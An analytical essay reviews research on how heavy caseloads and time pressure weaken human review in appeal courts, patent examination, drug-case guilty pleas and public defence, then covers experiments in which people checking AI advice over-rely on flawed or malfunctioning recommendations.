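Judges had suspected for years that heavy caseloads were making appeal courts more lenient towards trial courts. John Gibbons, a federal appeal judge, noticed that reversals, the appeal courts' version of overrides, had declined over the long term as cases multiplied. Richard Posner, also an appeal judge, wrote in 1996 that the courts were perhaps correcting fewer errors. Ten years later he wrote that they had absorbed the growth fairly painlessly and that he had no impression that quality had fallen. Because even an experienced judge could give such different accounts, impressions from inside the courts are probably not a good guide.

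The long-term figures don't establish whether judges review less closely as caseloads rise either, because the mix of cases changed along with the number. If prisoners file many more weak appeals, for example, the caseload rises and the reversal rate falls even when judges are as careful as before.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) draws on a surge in deportation appeals that fell unevenly on the federal courts. In early 2002 the US Attorney General ordered the Board of Immigration Appeals, an agency within the Justice Department, to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases. The board began to let single members uphold deportation orders without giving reasons. Thousands of people then appealed to the federal courts, mostly to two regional appeal courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Caseloads in those two courts rose by more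 than 40%, while the other regional courts saw much smaller increases.

Huang studied civil appeals, such as disputes about contracts, copyright and employment, rather than the immigration appeals themselves. The board's decisions had changed in quality as well as number, so a change in how often they were reversed would have been hard to interpret. Immigration appeals skip the trial courts, so the surge did not add to the workload of the judges whose civil rulings were under review. It could probably affect civil appeals only by adding to the appeal court's workload. Huang left out criminal and prisoner cases because Congress and the Supreme Court were changing the law on them at around the same time.

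He then compared the change in the two flooded courts with the change in nine others. Anything that affected reversals nationwide should have shown up in both groups, so the comparison would have removed it.

Three years into the surge in cases, the Second Circuit was reversing civil appeals about 3.8 percentage points less often than it otherwise would have, and the Ninth Circuit about four points less often. Their reversal rates before the surge had been roughly 10% and 13%. Reversals therefore fell by about a third, and in every 1,000 civil appeals, around 40 that would have succeeded at least in part now failed.

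Huang checked several other explanations. The drop in reversals was slightly larger when he counted only cases in which both sides had lawyers, so weak appeals from people representing themselves did not cause it. The number of civil appeals declined gently, as it did elsewhere. The shock of the September 11 attacks should have faded with time, but the drop grew.

The main weakness is that only two courts received the surge. Anything else that happened in both courts after 2002, and not elsewhere, could have contributed. Huang's method also tends to understate margins of error when so few courts are affected. He found no other court with the same pattern, which supports his finding, but he warns against assuming that the same increase in cases would always have the same effect.

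### A court that lost its judges and got them back

The Second Circuit had already faced a different kind of pressure, a shortage of judges. Between 1996 and 1998, judges left and the Senate stalled on confirming replacements, until five of the court's 13 seats were empty. The chief judge declared a judicial emergency. Four new judges took their seats in the second half of 1998.

Reversals in civil cases fell sharply as the seats emptied and rebounded once they were filled. Huang shows this in graphs without quantifying the change, but the episode is a useful check because the pressure came from fewer judges rather than more cases. Politics is also an unlikely cause, since four of the five judges who left were Republican appointees and all the new ones were Democratic appointees. The departures and the appointments therefore shifted the court in the same political direction, yet reversals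 fell during the first and rose after the second.

The rebound is also some of the best evidence on whether scrutiny recovers when pressure lifts. In Oliva and Sterman's model of a bank's lending centre, busy periods lowered standards permanently, but the Second Circuit seems to have recovered quickly after two hard years. Its relief came from new judges, who hadn't spent those years learning to cut corners, so an agency that only gives its existing reviewers fewer files may see less improvement.

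### Whether fewer reversals meant more mistakes

Fewer mistakes by trial judges probably do not explain the fall in reversals, since nothing about the surge should have made those judges better at civil cases.

Huang also takes seriously the possibility that overloaded appeal judges are wiser to defer to the trial judge. Appeal judges can improve on a trial judge's ruling partly because they have more time to think. If they lose that time, some of their reversals will be mistakes, so a court that forced itself to reverse as often as before might introduce errors. The loss of some of the 40 reversals per 1,000 appeals may therefore have done little harm, but Huang's data can't show how many because they don't record whether the right side won.

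Even on this reading, review gave litigants in New York a smaller chance of changing the result than it had a few years earlier. The written rules did not reflect this change, and the courts kept reciting the same legal standards. Huang calls the resulting differences between courts "silent splits" and notes that the Supreme Court would struggle to spot them, because it looks for disagreements in what judges write.

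It is unclear how the extra cases led to fewer reversals. The courts may have relied more on staff lawyers, heard less oral argument, or dismissed more points because lawyers had not raised them properly at trial. Judge Ruggero Aldisert suggested a simpler explanation, that upholding a decision takes less work than reversing it, because a reversal needs a long, researched opinion. Refusing a warrant in Utah likewise takes longer than granting one.

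### Adding judges in state courts

If heavy caseloads lead appeal courts to reverse fewer decisions, adding judges should lead to more reversals. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested this using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts between 1970 and 2024 and a record of when legislatures created new seats.

Each extra judgeship was associated with a 0.50 percentage point rise in the reversal rate (standard error 0.41). The 95% confidence interval, from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 1.31, is too wide to tell whether extra judges affect the rate.

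Huang's results link 40% more cases to a four-point drop in the reversal rate, which suggests that a 10% change in workload would shift the rate by roughly one point. Adding a thirteenth judge to a court of 12 cuts the cases per judge by about 8%, which should raise the reversal rate by about 0.8 points. That figure is well within Howell's interval, which also includes zero, so Howell's result does not contradict Huang's but adds little support for it.

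Few large changes were available to study, since only four of the courts gained four or more seats at once: Colorado and Michigan in 1974, Virginia in 2021 and Arizona in 2022. Legislatures also tend to add judges when cases are piling up. If a court gets 20% more judges and 20% more cases, each judge is as busy as before, and a study of new seats will show no effect even if workload matters a great deal.

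Howell also repeated Huang's analysis and got the same estimates with Huang's own data, but did not find the effect in opinions from CourtListener, a free online database.

The successful replication rules out a simple calculation error by Huang, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same records. The failed one is harder to interpret. Howell blames the quality of the CourtListener data, with good reason. Huang used the federal courts' administrative records, which list the outcome of each appeal. Howell used software to infer outcomes from the text of opinions, and a manual check found a different outcome about 14% of the time.

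The mix of opinions in the database could also matter. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse than when they affirm. If an overloaded court stopped publishing some of its routine affirmances, its reversal rate in a database of mostly published opinions would look higher, which could hide a real fall. This is only a possible explanation, and Howell says that CourtListener covers federal courts much better than state ones. The administrative records deserve more weight, but the mismatch leaves some doubt about a finding that rests on only two courts.

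Howell also criticizes Huang's earlier study for not using newer statistical methods, which economists developed for reforms that reach different places at different times. This criticism matters less here because the surge reached both courts at once.

### Patent examiners who get less time with each promotion

Caseload affects review mainly through the time available for each case, and the US Patent Office changes that time by rule. Its examiners, who decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, have about 19 hours on average to read an application, search earlier patents and publications, write up their objections and answer the applicant's arguments. Each promotion cuts that time by 10 to 15 percent, on the theory that senior examiners work faster. Examiners at the highest grade studied get about half as much time as those at the lowest.

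Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with her earlier self, which removes the differences between strict and lenient examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better inventions. Some promotions and pay rises do not change the time allowance, which helped separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

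As examination time halved, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman also report this as a 15 to 28 percent increase, which implies that examiners initially granted about two thirds of applications. Rejections therefore fell from about a third of applications to between 14% and 23%, a drop of roughly 30% to 60%.

The examiners searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which fits a shortage of time. Obviousness rejections take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious next step. One examiner said in a report that the Patent Office had commissioned that there was "not enough time to do a proper job on a case".

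Frakes and Wasserman had an outside check on quality, which Huang lacked. Many inventors apply for the same patent in Europe and Japan, where the legal tests are similar and the offices spend more on each application. After examiners' time per application fell, the patents they granted were less likely to have also been granted by those offices. The extra grants were therefore probably worse than average and included applications that a fuller review would have stopped. Foreign offices can also be wrong, so this comparison doesn't give a true detection rate, but it comes much closer than a reversal rate does.

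In later work, the two researchers estimated that doubling examiners' time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). The figure is a projection from how examiners behave at different grades, since the office has not tried doubling their time.

When reviewers have less time, the law's default outcome determines which way their decisions shift. A patent examiner must grant the patent unless she can show why not, and a grant needs almost no written justification. With less time she finds fewer reasons to refuse, so more applications succeed. Appeal courts under pressure drifted towards upholding the trial judge, which is the default when nobody finds a reason to object. For AI decisions, the default is usually whatever the system recommended. If a reviewer has to explain her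 decision only when she disagrees, a shortage of time should push her towards agreement. That would mean more wrongful denials in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where clinicians review the denials, and more wrongful approvals in a system where people review approvals.

Nineteen hours for a patent examination is much longer than most reviews of AI output take. Halving that time still left examiners with most of a working day or more, but their scrutiny fell anyway. Cutting a six-minute review to three minutes might not have the same proportional effect. Still, the result shows that experienced specialists, working on one application at a time, could not make up for the lost hours with skill.

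### Deadlines that name slow judges

Twice a year, federal courts publish a list of judges who have left motions undecided for more than six months. Judges dislike appearing on this "six-month list", so the approaching deadline gives them a reason to hurry even when their caseload hasn't changed.

Two studies of the list partly disagree, as de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the Utah article. Both found that judges facing the deadline decide faster. The 2020 study, by Miguel de Figueiredo and another group of co-authors, found that these judges also appeared to make more mistakes, but Jonathan Petkun's 2023 working paper found mixed results on mistakes.

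Posner had warned about the informal version of this practice in the appeal courts, where judges must explain overdue opinions to their colleagues. If judges think that others rate them only on speed, he wrote, "they will speed up, all right", and the quality of their decisions may suffer considerably. Huang identifies this as the problem of measurable and unmeasurable work that Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed. Both studies of the six-month list support the prediction about speed, but only one supports the prediction about quality, and the other is inconclusive on that point.

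## Whether caseload explains guilty pleas that skip trials and laboratory tests

Overloaded appeal judges and patent examiners still open every file, but a guilty plea lets a court skip most of its review. At a drug trial, the prosecution has to prove what the substance was, and the defence lawyer can cross-examine the police officer who tested it and the chemist who retested it. If the defendant pleads guilty, none of this is required, and often no chemist has tested the substance.

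Lawyers and judges have long blamed caseload for guilty pleas that skip trials and laboratory tests. They argue that there are too many cases to try, so most must end in a plea deal. If they are right, hiring more judges and lawyers should bring back some of those trials and tests.

### Guilty pleas before the laboratory test

The field tests that police use on suspect powder cost a couple of dollars each. They can give misleading results if they react with a legal substance, if bad storage has spoiled the chemicals, or if an officer misjudges the colour. Manufacturers typically tell users to confirm results in a laboratory.

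In *Guilty until Proven Innocent*, Miller, Heaton and Sturges (2023) surveyed police and prosecutors across the country for the University of Pennsylvania's Quattrone Center, a criminal justice institute. All 18 prosecutors' offices that responded required a laboratory test before a drug case went to trial, but 16 of them let defendants plead guilty without one.

Eighteen offices is a small sample, so the national share could be quite different, but laboratories report a similar pattern. Two thirds of US drug laboratories say nobody asks them to test samples in cases with plea agreements. Even when they have the sample, 46% will not test it once the defendant has pleaded guilty. The mistakes therefore tend to stay hidden, and a prosecutor who looks only at known errors will think the kits work well.

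Miller and colleagues estimate that police use colour tests in about 773,000 drug arrests a year, half of the total, and that roughly 30,000 of those arrests involve people who had no illegal drugs. That would be an error in about 4% of the arrests, but the true rate is unknown because laboratories don't routinely test a random sample of positive results. When police in Savannah, Georgia, checked 39 positive results, the laboratory found no controlled substance in six (15%). It is unclear how the police chose those cases, so the figure can't be applied to the whole country.

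The estimate of 30,000 also counts arrests, not convictions. Prosecutors presumably drop some of these cases, and the estimate doesn't show how many of those arrested plead guilty.

An innocent person can have a good reason to plead guilty. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *False Positive*, many people arrested after a field test cannot afford bail, and prosecutors let them choose between pleading guilty and leaving jail or staying there until the laboratory results arrive. If the results will take months and a plea brings immediate release, pleading guilty may seem better even to someone who knows that the powder the police tested was baking soda.

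About 95% of cases end without a trial, so most drug defendants never reach the stage where the strict rule about laboratory tests applies. This undercuts the argument by supporters of the kits that errors are harmless because nobody designed the kits to provide evidence for a trial.

Some police forces may not have used the kits as a check. Two agencies told Miller and colleagues that they had stopped buying the kits because officers arrested and charged suspects whatever the result.

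### Connecticut's busy and quiet courts

The caseload explanation is still in use. The Association of Prosecuting Attorneys' *Nationwide Case Backlogs Findings Report* (2024) lists more plea bargains and more dismissals among the possible results of excessive caseloads. In the early 1970s, the US Supreme Court similarly wrote that a full trial for every charge would require many times more judges and courtrooms.

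The court's arithmetic for a world without guilty pleas is surely right, but it doesn't follow that a court with half as many cases would hold more trials.

*A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure* (Heumann, 1975) looked for that effect in Connecticut's Superior Courts, which handled the state's more serious crimes. Trials made up an average of 8.7% of the cases these courts resolved between 1880 and 1954. The three quietest courts averaged between 34 and 73 cases a year and the three busiest between 261 and 332, but after about 1910 the two groups tried similar shares of their cases. In some years the quiet courts tried a smaller share than the busy ones.

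These figures show that guilty pleas dominated long before modern caseloads. They are weaker evidence about caseload pressure, because a court with five times the cases may also have five times the judges. Nardulli (1979) made this objection in *The Caseload Controversy and the Study of Criminal Courts*. In Chicago, seven judges handled about 750 criminal cases each in the late 1920s, while 16 judges handled about 267 each in 1972. Caseload per judge fell by almost two thirds, so we can't assume that courts have become steadily busier.

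Heumann's best evidence came from a 1971 change in the law that moved many lesser felonies to a lower court. The Superior Courts kept the same number of judges (35) and prosecutors (31). In the three busiest courts, the number of cases roughly halved, but the share that went to trial barely moved. In Hartford, it rose from 3.0% to 3.2%.

His figures also cover the years before the change. The percentages below come from his counts of how the courts resolved their cases.

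| Year | Cases resolved | Guilty plea | Dropped or dismissed | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 2,066 | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| 1970–71 | 5,213 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 1972–73 | 3,004 | 75% | 22% | 4% |

Over the first four years the number of cases grew two and a half times and the share of trials almost halved, as the caseload explanation predicts. But the share of guilty pleas also fell, and the share of cases that prosecutors or judges dropped nearly doubled. Heumann's figures fit his suggestion that busy prosecutors might abandon marginal cases they would once have pursued for a plea.

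When caseload pressure eased, the number of trials did not recover. The courts held 114 in 1972–73, compared with 164 six years earlier, when they had about 30% fewer cases. This resembles the bank in Oliva and Sterman's model, where busy periods permanently lowered standards. But the Connecticut evidence is only suggestive, because the law changed the mix of cases as well as the number, and trials might have recovered after Heumann's study ended. Some of the dropped cases were also part of plea deals, since a defendant with two files could plead guilty in one and have the other dropped.

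### What lawyers learn in their first year

If caseload does not explain most guilty pleas, beliefs about guilt and sentencing may. Heumann interviewed 71 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers in Connecticut. Nearly all of them believed that 80% to 90% of defendants in the Superior Courts were guilty, that many of these had no real grounds for a defence, and that a plea earned a lighter sentence. Given those beliefs, pleading guilty makes sense for most defendants even when the court has few cases.

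Heumann later turned this research into a book. The political scientist Lynn Mather's review, *Plea Bargaining Reexamined* (1979), reports his finding that new lawyers arrived expecting courtroom battles and that their colleagues taught them otherwise. If a defence lawyer filed motions or demanded trials without what others considered a real dispute, prosecutors might refuse to show him their files or negotiate with him, and his clients might get longer sentences.

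Mather had studied Los Angeles, where the penalties were weaker. Defence lawyers there didn't think filing motions harmed their clients, and prosecutors had less freedom to drop weak cases. Los Angeles hired its public defenders through the civil service, whereas judges appointed them in Connecticut. Los Angeles tried 11.6% of its felony cases in 1970, about three times Connecticut's share in 1972–73. The two places differed in other ways, including their sentencing laws, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. It does suggest that a reviewer is more likely to object if the people whose work she checks can't punish her for it.

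Most defendants may well be guilty, but that is a poor reason to skip the laboratory test. If 96 of 100 people with a positive field test had drugs, a lawyer who advised all 100 to plead guilty could not tell which four were innocent. A laboratory test would usually identify them, and it costs little compared with a trial.

### Spare time in Chicago

Nardulli tested the caseload explanation on a sample of 816 individual felony cases from Chicago in 1972 and 1973. The number of cases on a judge's docket ranged from 109 to 559 during those two years. If caseload pressure caused pleas, defendants should have pleaded guilty more often, and for lighter sentences, when dockets were full.

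He found neither effect. Prosecutors also did not become less likely to take a case to trial after negotiations failed. He allowed for differences in the seriousness of the crime, the evidence and the defendant, which Heumann could not do with yearly totals.

Nardulli's explanation was that the courts had time to spare. Judges spent two or three hours a day on the bench, and each courtroom finished about one case per working day, even though about 70% of cases ended in a guilty plea or dismissal. When more cases arrived, judges closed more of them in the same ways. Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers together controlled the courtroom, and they all wanted to finish cases quickly.

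Caseload still mattered to the sentences of defendants whose lawyers filed legal motions. Nardulli estimated that, after a jury trial for a typical armed robbery, a defendant whose lawyer had filed two motions could expect a longer sentence than one whose lawyer had filed none. The difference was about 57 months when the judge's docket was light and about 182 months when it was heavy. The estimate rests on only 95 trials, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But it raises the possibility that pressure increases the penalty for insisting on a check, even when it does not change how many people insist.

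### Why comparisons of courts, years and weeks disagree

However, other research in Illinois found that, across 101 circuit courts, felony guilty pleas were more common where felony caseloads were heavier, after allowing for differences in the courts' structure and procedures. The relationship was stable between 1973 and 1984.

Marvell, Luskin and Moody (1988), in *Court Congestion and Trial Rates*, counted 17 earlier quantitative studies of whether congested courts hold fewer trials. Ten found little or no relationship, six found fewer trials with more congestion, and one found the reverse. Counting studies is crude because a study of two courts gets the same weight as a study of ninety. Marvell and colleagues also thought most of the designs were inadequate.

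Backlogs and guilty pleas can each affect the other. A large backlog may lead judges to encourage pleas, but a judge who receives few pleas will also build up a backlog. The first effect links large backlogs with many pleas and the second links them with few, so the two could cancel out. Marvell and colleagues suspected that this had happened in Nardulli's Chicago data.

Their own study followed courts in eleven states for seven to 16 years and compared each court with itself over time. They tested whether a court's backlog in the previous two years helped predict its trials in a given year, after accounting for its past trials. In several states, including California and Ohio, larger backlogs preceded more trials, perhaps because managers were trying to clear the docket. The share of cases that went to trial seldom changed. The researchers found "virtually no support" for the idea that courts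 respond to congestion by cutting trials and emphasising guilty pleas.

This is probably the strongest evidence against the caseload explanation, but a study of backlogs could miss one response to caseload. If judges handle many more cases by accepting pleas faster, the backlog may never grow. In most of the eleven states, courts did keep up with new cases almost one for one. Meanwhile, the share of cases that went to jury trial fell in nine of the states over roughly a decade, usually by 30% to 50%. The study does not explain that fall. Its method tracked year-to-year changes within each court and could filter out statewide trends, so it was poorly suited to explaining a slow, general decline.

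Dunlea and Stemen (2026) compared weeks instead of years, using about half a million felony and misdemeanour cases that prosecutors in 19 of Colorado's 23 judicial districts resolved between 2021 and 2024. A district's active caseload in a given week typically differed from its average by about 6%, and sometimes by as much as 15%. In busier weeks, prosecutors resolved fewer cases through plea deals and dismissals rose to compensate, Dunlea explains in Westword's *Colorado criminal cases dismissed at higher rate when prosecutors face heavier workloads*. The fall in pleas was clearest for misdemeanours, according to the American Society of Criminology's *Special Issue of Criminology & Public Policy Examines Prosecutors*.

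So pressure in Colorado reduced guilty pleas, the opposite of the usual claim. This is plausible because dropping a case takes less work than securing a plea. A plea is quicker than a trial, but somebody still has to review the evidence, make an offer, negotiate and attend a hearing.

Some of the weekly pattern could reflect the timing of pleas rather than a change in how cases eventually end. A prosecutor who is busy this week may postpone a plea until next week, and a week with few pleas leaves more cases open.

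These findings could all be correct, because they are answers to different questions. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the percentage of cases that end in a guilty plea at two courts.

| | Quiet court | Busy court |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 80% | 88% |
| Unusually busy week | 78% | 86% |
| Ordinary week, a year after hiring more staff | 80% | 88% |

Comparing the two courts shows more pleas where caseloads are heavier, as in Illinois. Comparing weeks shows fewer pleas under pressure, as in Colorado, and comparing the years before and after the hiring shows no effect, as in Connecticut. The comparison between courts cannot show whether years of heavy caseloads led the busy court to rely on pleas or whether it has more of the kinds of case in which people plead guilty. The weekly comparison largely avoids that problem but reveals little about habits that take years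 to form.

The findings also depend on which outcome researchers count. Heumann counted trials, while the Illinois and Colorado research counted pleas. If dismissals rise fast enough, pleas and trials can both make up a smaller share of cases, as they did in Connecticut before 1971. An agency that wants to know how the people reviewing its AI's decisions respond to pressure should therefore record how every case ends and which cases are never finished.

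### Overloaded defence lawyers

The defence lawyer is most likely to insist on a laboratory test, so her workload may matter more than the judge's. Public defenders often carry more cases than professional guidelines recommend. Systematic evidence of how this affects defendants has been lacking, according to research publicised by the National Association for Public Defense.

The effect of caseload is difficult to measure by comparing busy lawyers with less busy ones. A supervisor may give extra cases to her best lawyers, who get good results despite the load, or give the hardest cases to lawyers with few others. *The Impact of Working Conditions on Productivity* (Mahler, 2025) addresses this problem by using strict rules for assigning cases in two states. When a rule decides who gets the next case, similar defendants can end up with lawyers whose workloads differ for reasons unrelated to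 either defendant. Mahler combines the case records with detailed data on how defenders spend their time, which could help to show whether a heavy load reduces the work done on every case, shifts effort towards a few serious ones, or both.

The way lawyers are paid can change their effort even when their caseload stays the same. Six counties in North Carolina switched from paying court-appointed lawyers by the hour to paying a flat fee per finished case, while the other counties kept hourly pay. *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense* compares the changes in the two groups and finds that the flat fee made defendants 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to be incarcerated. A lawyer on a flat fee earns nothing extra for an hour spent questioning the evidence. Paying per finished case seems to have drawn effort away from the part of the job that is harder to measure, as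 Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis predicts. An agency that pays contractors for each AI decision they review would take a similar risk.

Some offices split each defence among several lawyers so that they spend less time waiting in courtrooms. One handles the preliminary hearing, another negotiates and a third goes to trial. But information can get lost when one lawyer hands the case to the next. One former Philadelphia defender recalled that he sometimes spent as much time finding or recreating lost files as preparing for trial. The American Bar Association recommends that one lawyer handle the whole case.

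Abrams and Goonetilleke tested part of that advice in *Assembly-Line Public Defense* (2025). In 2015 and 2016, Philadelphia's public defender office began keeping the same trial lawyer on less serious felony cases when the court postponed the trial. Because the office introduced the change in stages, the researchers could separate its effects from those of other changes over the same period. They found no evidence that keeping the same lawyer made conviction less likely or shortened time in custody.

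The change was only partial, because different lawyers still handled the earlier stages. Abrams and Goonetilleke also could not measure whether clients trusted their lawyers more. Overworked lawyers may not have had time to use their better knowledge of a case. Or the gains and losses may have balanced out, since a new lawyer may lack some information but notice something the first one missed. An overloaded office should probably not expect better results just from assigning each case to one person, whether its staff defend clients or check an AI system's decisions.

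### When skipping the check suits everyone

Most studies that followed the same courts over time found little change in trials as caseload pressure rose or fell, so the evidence does not support the simple claim that caseload causes guilty pleas. Caseload may have helped establish guilty pleas as a habit in some courts, and the Illinois results are consistent with that. The clearest short-term effect was in Colorado, where prosecutors dropped more cases.

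Whether dropping cases does harm depends on which cases prosecutors drop. If they drop those with the weakest evidence, some innocent people may avoid prosecution. If they drop those that would take the most work, they may lose strong cases and keep a simple one that rests on a faulty field test. For AI decisions, the harm also depends on what happens once a case is abandoned. A suspect is left alone if an overloaded office abandons a fraud investigation, but a claimant whose benefits claim is abandoned receives no benefits.

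None of these studies counted laboratory tests, so they are only indirect evidence about the drug cases. Still, the 16 prosecutors' offices that accept pleas before testing do so as a general practice, not just in busy weeks. The practice would probably survive a fall in caseload, because the prosecutor gets a certain conviction, the judge closes a case, the defence lawyer moves on to her next client, and the defendant goes home. An innocent defendant is left with a criminal record, but on the day of the hearing he may want the deal as much as anybody.

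A similar arrangement could develop around AI. Suppose a benefits agency offered claimants an immediate partial payment if they accepted an AI system's decision without human review. Claimants who needed the money would often take the offer. The agency would save on reviewers, and its records would show few disputes. Hiring more reviewers would not help much if claimants had already given up their right to a review.

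Extra capacity could help if it shortened the wait for laboratory results. A jailed defendant who can get a result tomorrow has much less reason to plead guilty today than one who must wait months. Forensic tests in Colorado can take months, according to Westword, and prosecutors there have to choose which cases to send for analysis first. More chemists might prevent more false guilty pleas than more judges would, although none of these studies tested that.

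Miller and colleagues recommend a laboratory test whenever a court accepts a guilty plea, with a right to withdraw the plea if the laboratory finds no drugs. A defendant could then leave jail at once without giving up the test. They also suggest that police who keep using the kits should give people accused of simple possession a citation and release them, which would remove the pressure to plead guilty to get out of jail. Police could also replace the kits with handheld instruments that identify a substance by its molecular structure. These can cost more than $20,000 each, but a centre funded by the National Institute of Justice found that they cost about as much over time as the disposable kits.

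## Experiments on people who check AI output

In an experiment, researchers choose the errors in advance, so they can count how many of them participants catch. They can't do this with court records, which rarely show which decisions were wrong. They can also give some participants less time than others and compare the results.

### Checking advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), paid online participants treated a series of imaginary sick aliens. For each alien, they had to work out which medicine best fitted its symptoms and its own set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

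Some participants saw the AI's recommendation, with a short reason, alongside the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a mixture. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a clock that suggested 60 seconds per alien. The clock turned red if they took longer, but they could carry on.

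| Group | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| AI's answer first | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| AI's answer first | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

The score gives half credit for a second-best medicine. The last column shows how often people chose the AI's answer when a better one existed.

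When the AI's answer came first, the timer raised the share of flawed advice that people followed from 41% to 59%. The average score hardly changed, because people worked faster mainly by relying on an AI that was usually right. At these speeds, a participant finishes about 29 puzzles in a session instead of 16 with nearly the same average score, which would probably please a manager. But she also follows about seven flawed recommendations per session, up from two or three.

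The first experiment, with 159 participants, had a less clear result. The timer went on and off every five minutes, and people followed 51% of the flawed advice without it and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept working quickly after the timer disappeared, which would have hidden part of its effect. If so, five minutes of pressure was enough to produce something like the lasting fall in standards in Oliva and Sterman's model of a bank. But Swaroop and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the second experiment did not test whether the habit lasts.

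They also describe two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time stuck less closely to the AI's suggestion. Cao and colleagues studied people who answered before seeing the AI's advice, and found that less time to reconsider usually made them follow the AI less. Both results are consistent with hurried people keeping whichever answer they already have. Hurried patent examiners and appeal judges similarly moved towards the default.

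These experiments varied how much time people had but kept the number of waiting cases the same. The experiments below varied neither, so they are mostly useful for showing what goes wrong when time is not the obvious problem.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its advice to get worse. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

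Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because all the advice in the last block was wrong, 58% is also the share of wrong advice they caught there, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Half of the participants listened to each recording and classified it before they saw the AI's advice, so the researchers could measure their unassisted accuracy. It did not decline. In each of the last three blocks, however, participants were less accurate with the AI's advice than these doctors had been without it. Some of the doctors who answered first changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

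Answering before seeing the AI's advice made no overall difference to accuracy. In the last block, the doctors who answered first scored 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, so the gap may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that deciding first protects people from bad advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. In their study of 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simple explanations.

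The doctors' confidence may help explain the difference. As the AI got worse, they became less sure of their own answers, although their unassisted accuracy held steady. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly than their confidence in themselves. This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the AI has an 86% chance of being right when they disagree, so she should usually defer to it. Her mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure, and nobody told her which of her answers had been correct.

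Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline afterwards without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it.

A hospital could have pooled its doctors' first answers to spot the malfunction more reliably than they did. If doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, they should disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 26% of recordings, and with an always-wrong one on 80%. That jump would be obvious in a log, even if each doctor blamed herself for the disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to spot such malfunctions. So it may be worth having reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's, even if this doesn't improve their final decisions.

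The experiment was an extreme test, since a real AI would seldom go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The blocks also always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the image from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. But the mismatch alone probably didn't cause the fall, because the doctors' unassisted answers were based on the same mismatched recordings and did not get worse.

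In the first block, participants scored 81%. They would have scored 90% by always accepting the AI's advice, so they also rejected good advice. Fact-checkers made the same kind of mistake in an experiment described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. An institution that replaces junior reviewers with senior ones should therefore catch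 more errors, but it may still miss many. Warnings may not stop reviewers from following wrong advice either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians did so even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation of an AI's reasoning might help reviewers who don't know when to trust it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 evaluators and 48 real entries to a competition for health projects. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. One group worked alone, another saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and a third also saw GPT-4's written reasons.

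Across 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person, evaluators who had the AI's advice were 19% more likely to agree with it, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons increased agreement further but didn't lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. Evaluators seemed to agree because the text was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

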